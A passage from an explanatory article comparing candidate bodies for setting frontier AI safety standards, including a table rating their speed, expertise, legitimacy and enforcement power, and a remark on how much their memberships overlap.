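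OpenAI's defence is that industry standards would "complement—not replace" federal safeguards and democratic control, but for now there are few federal safeguards to complement. The companies turned to a private body because the public one stalled. Li reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If so, a private text could become the draft of a public rule, as has happened with other American safety standards. Whether the Authority is a first step towards federal rules or a substitute for them depends on what Congress does next. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that founding another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body as a way of responding to worries about risk.

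### Speed against authority

The ratings below are judgements, and those for the two developers' proposals are provisional because neither body exists yet.

| Candidate | Speed | Frontier expertise | Legitimacy | International reach | Power to enforce | Effect on ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appia Foundation | Probably fast | Medium | Medium: open specifications, industry members | Companies in Europe, Asia and North America | Contracts, perhaps insurers | Supplements |
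| MLCommons | Fast | Medium | Medium | Wide, through SC 42 | None of its own | Supplements |
| Frontier Model Forum | Fast | High | Low | Developers' own operations | Peer pressure | Supplements |
| Government institutes | Medium | High | High among members | Ten members, without China | Whatever their governments grant | Supplements |
| Hiroshima reporting | Fast, but sets no limits | Varies by reporter | High: G7 and OECD | Wide | Publicity | Supplements |
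| OpenAI's plan | Unknown | High | Medium: governments decide, but the US leads | Potentially wide | National laws, if passed | Could replace them at the frontier |
| Standards Authority | Probably fastest | High | Low without public oversight | Three American companies at first | Undecided | Could replace them at the frontier |

A standards body can reach agreement fastest by consulting fewer people, but that usually makes its standards less legitimate. The institutes come closest to combining expertise with public authority, though most lack power over developers and would need their governments to grant it.

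None of the candidates could easily take over the whole of ISO's role. A text by three companies from one country, for example, would be unlikely to qualify as an international standard under the WTO committee's principles. A law could still cite it directly, and the European Commission's proposed reform of standardisation might make that easier in Europe.

The candidates are also less separate than they look in the table. OpenAI helped found Appia and the Frontier Model Forum, takes part in SC 42, submits its models to CAISI, and is planning the Standards Authority with Google. Google also belongs to Appia and the Forum. If the Forum, Appia and the Authority all endorsed the same test, a standards committee shouldn't count that as three independent opinions.
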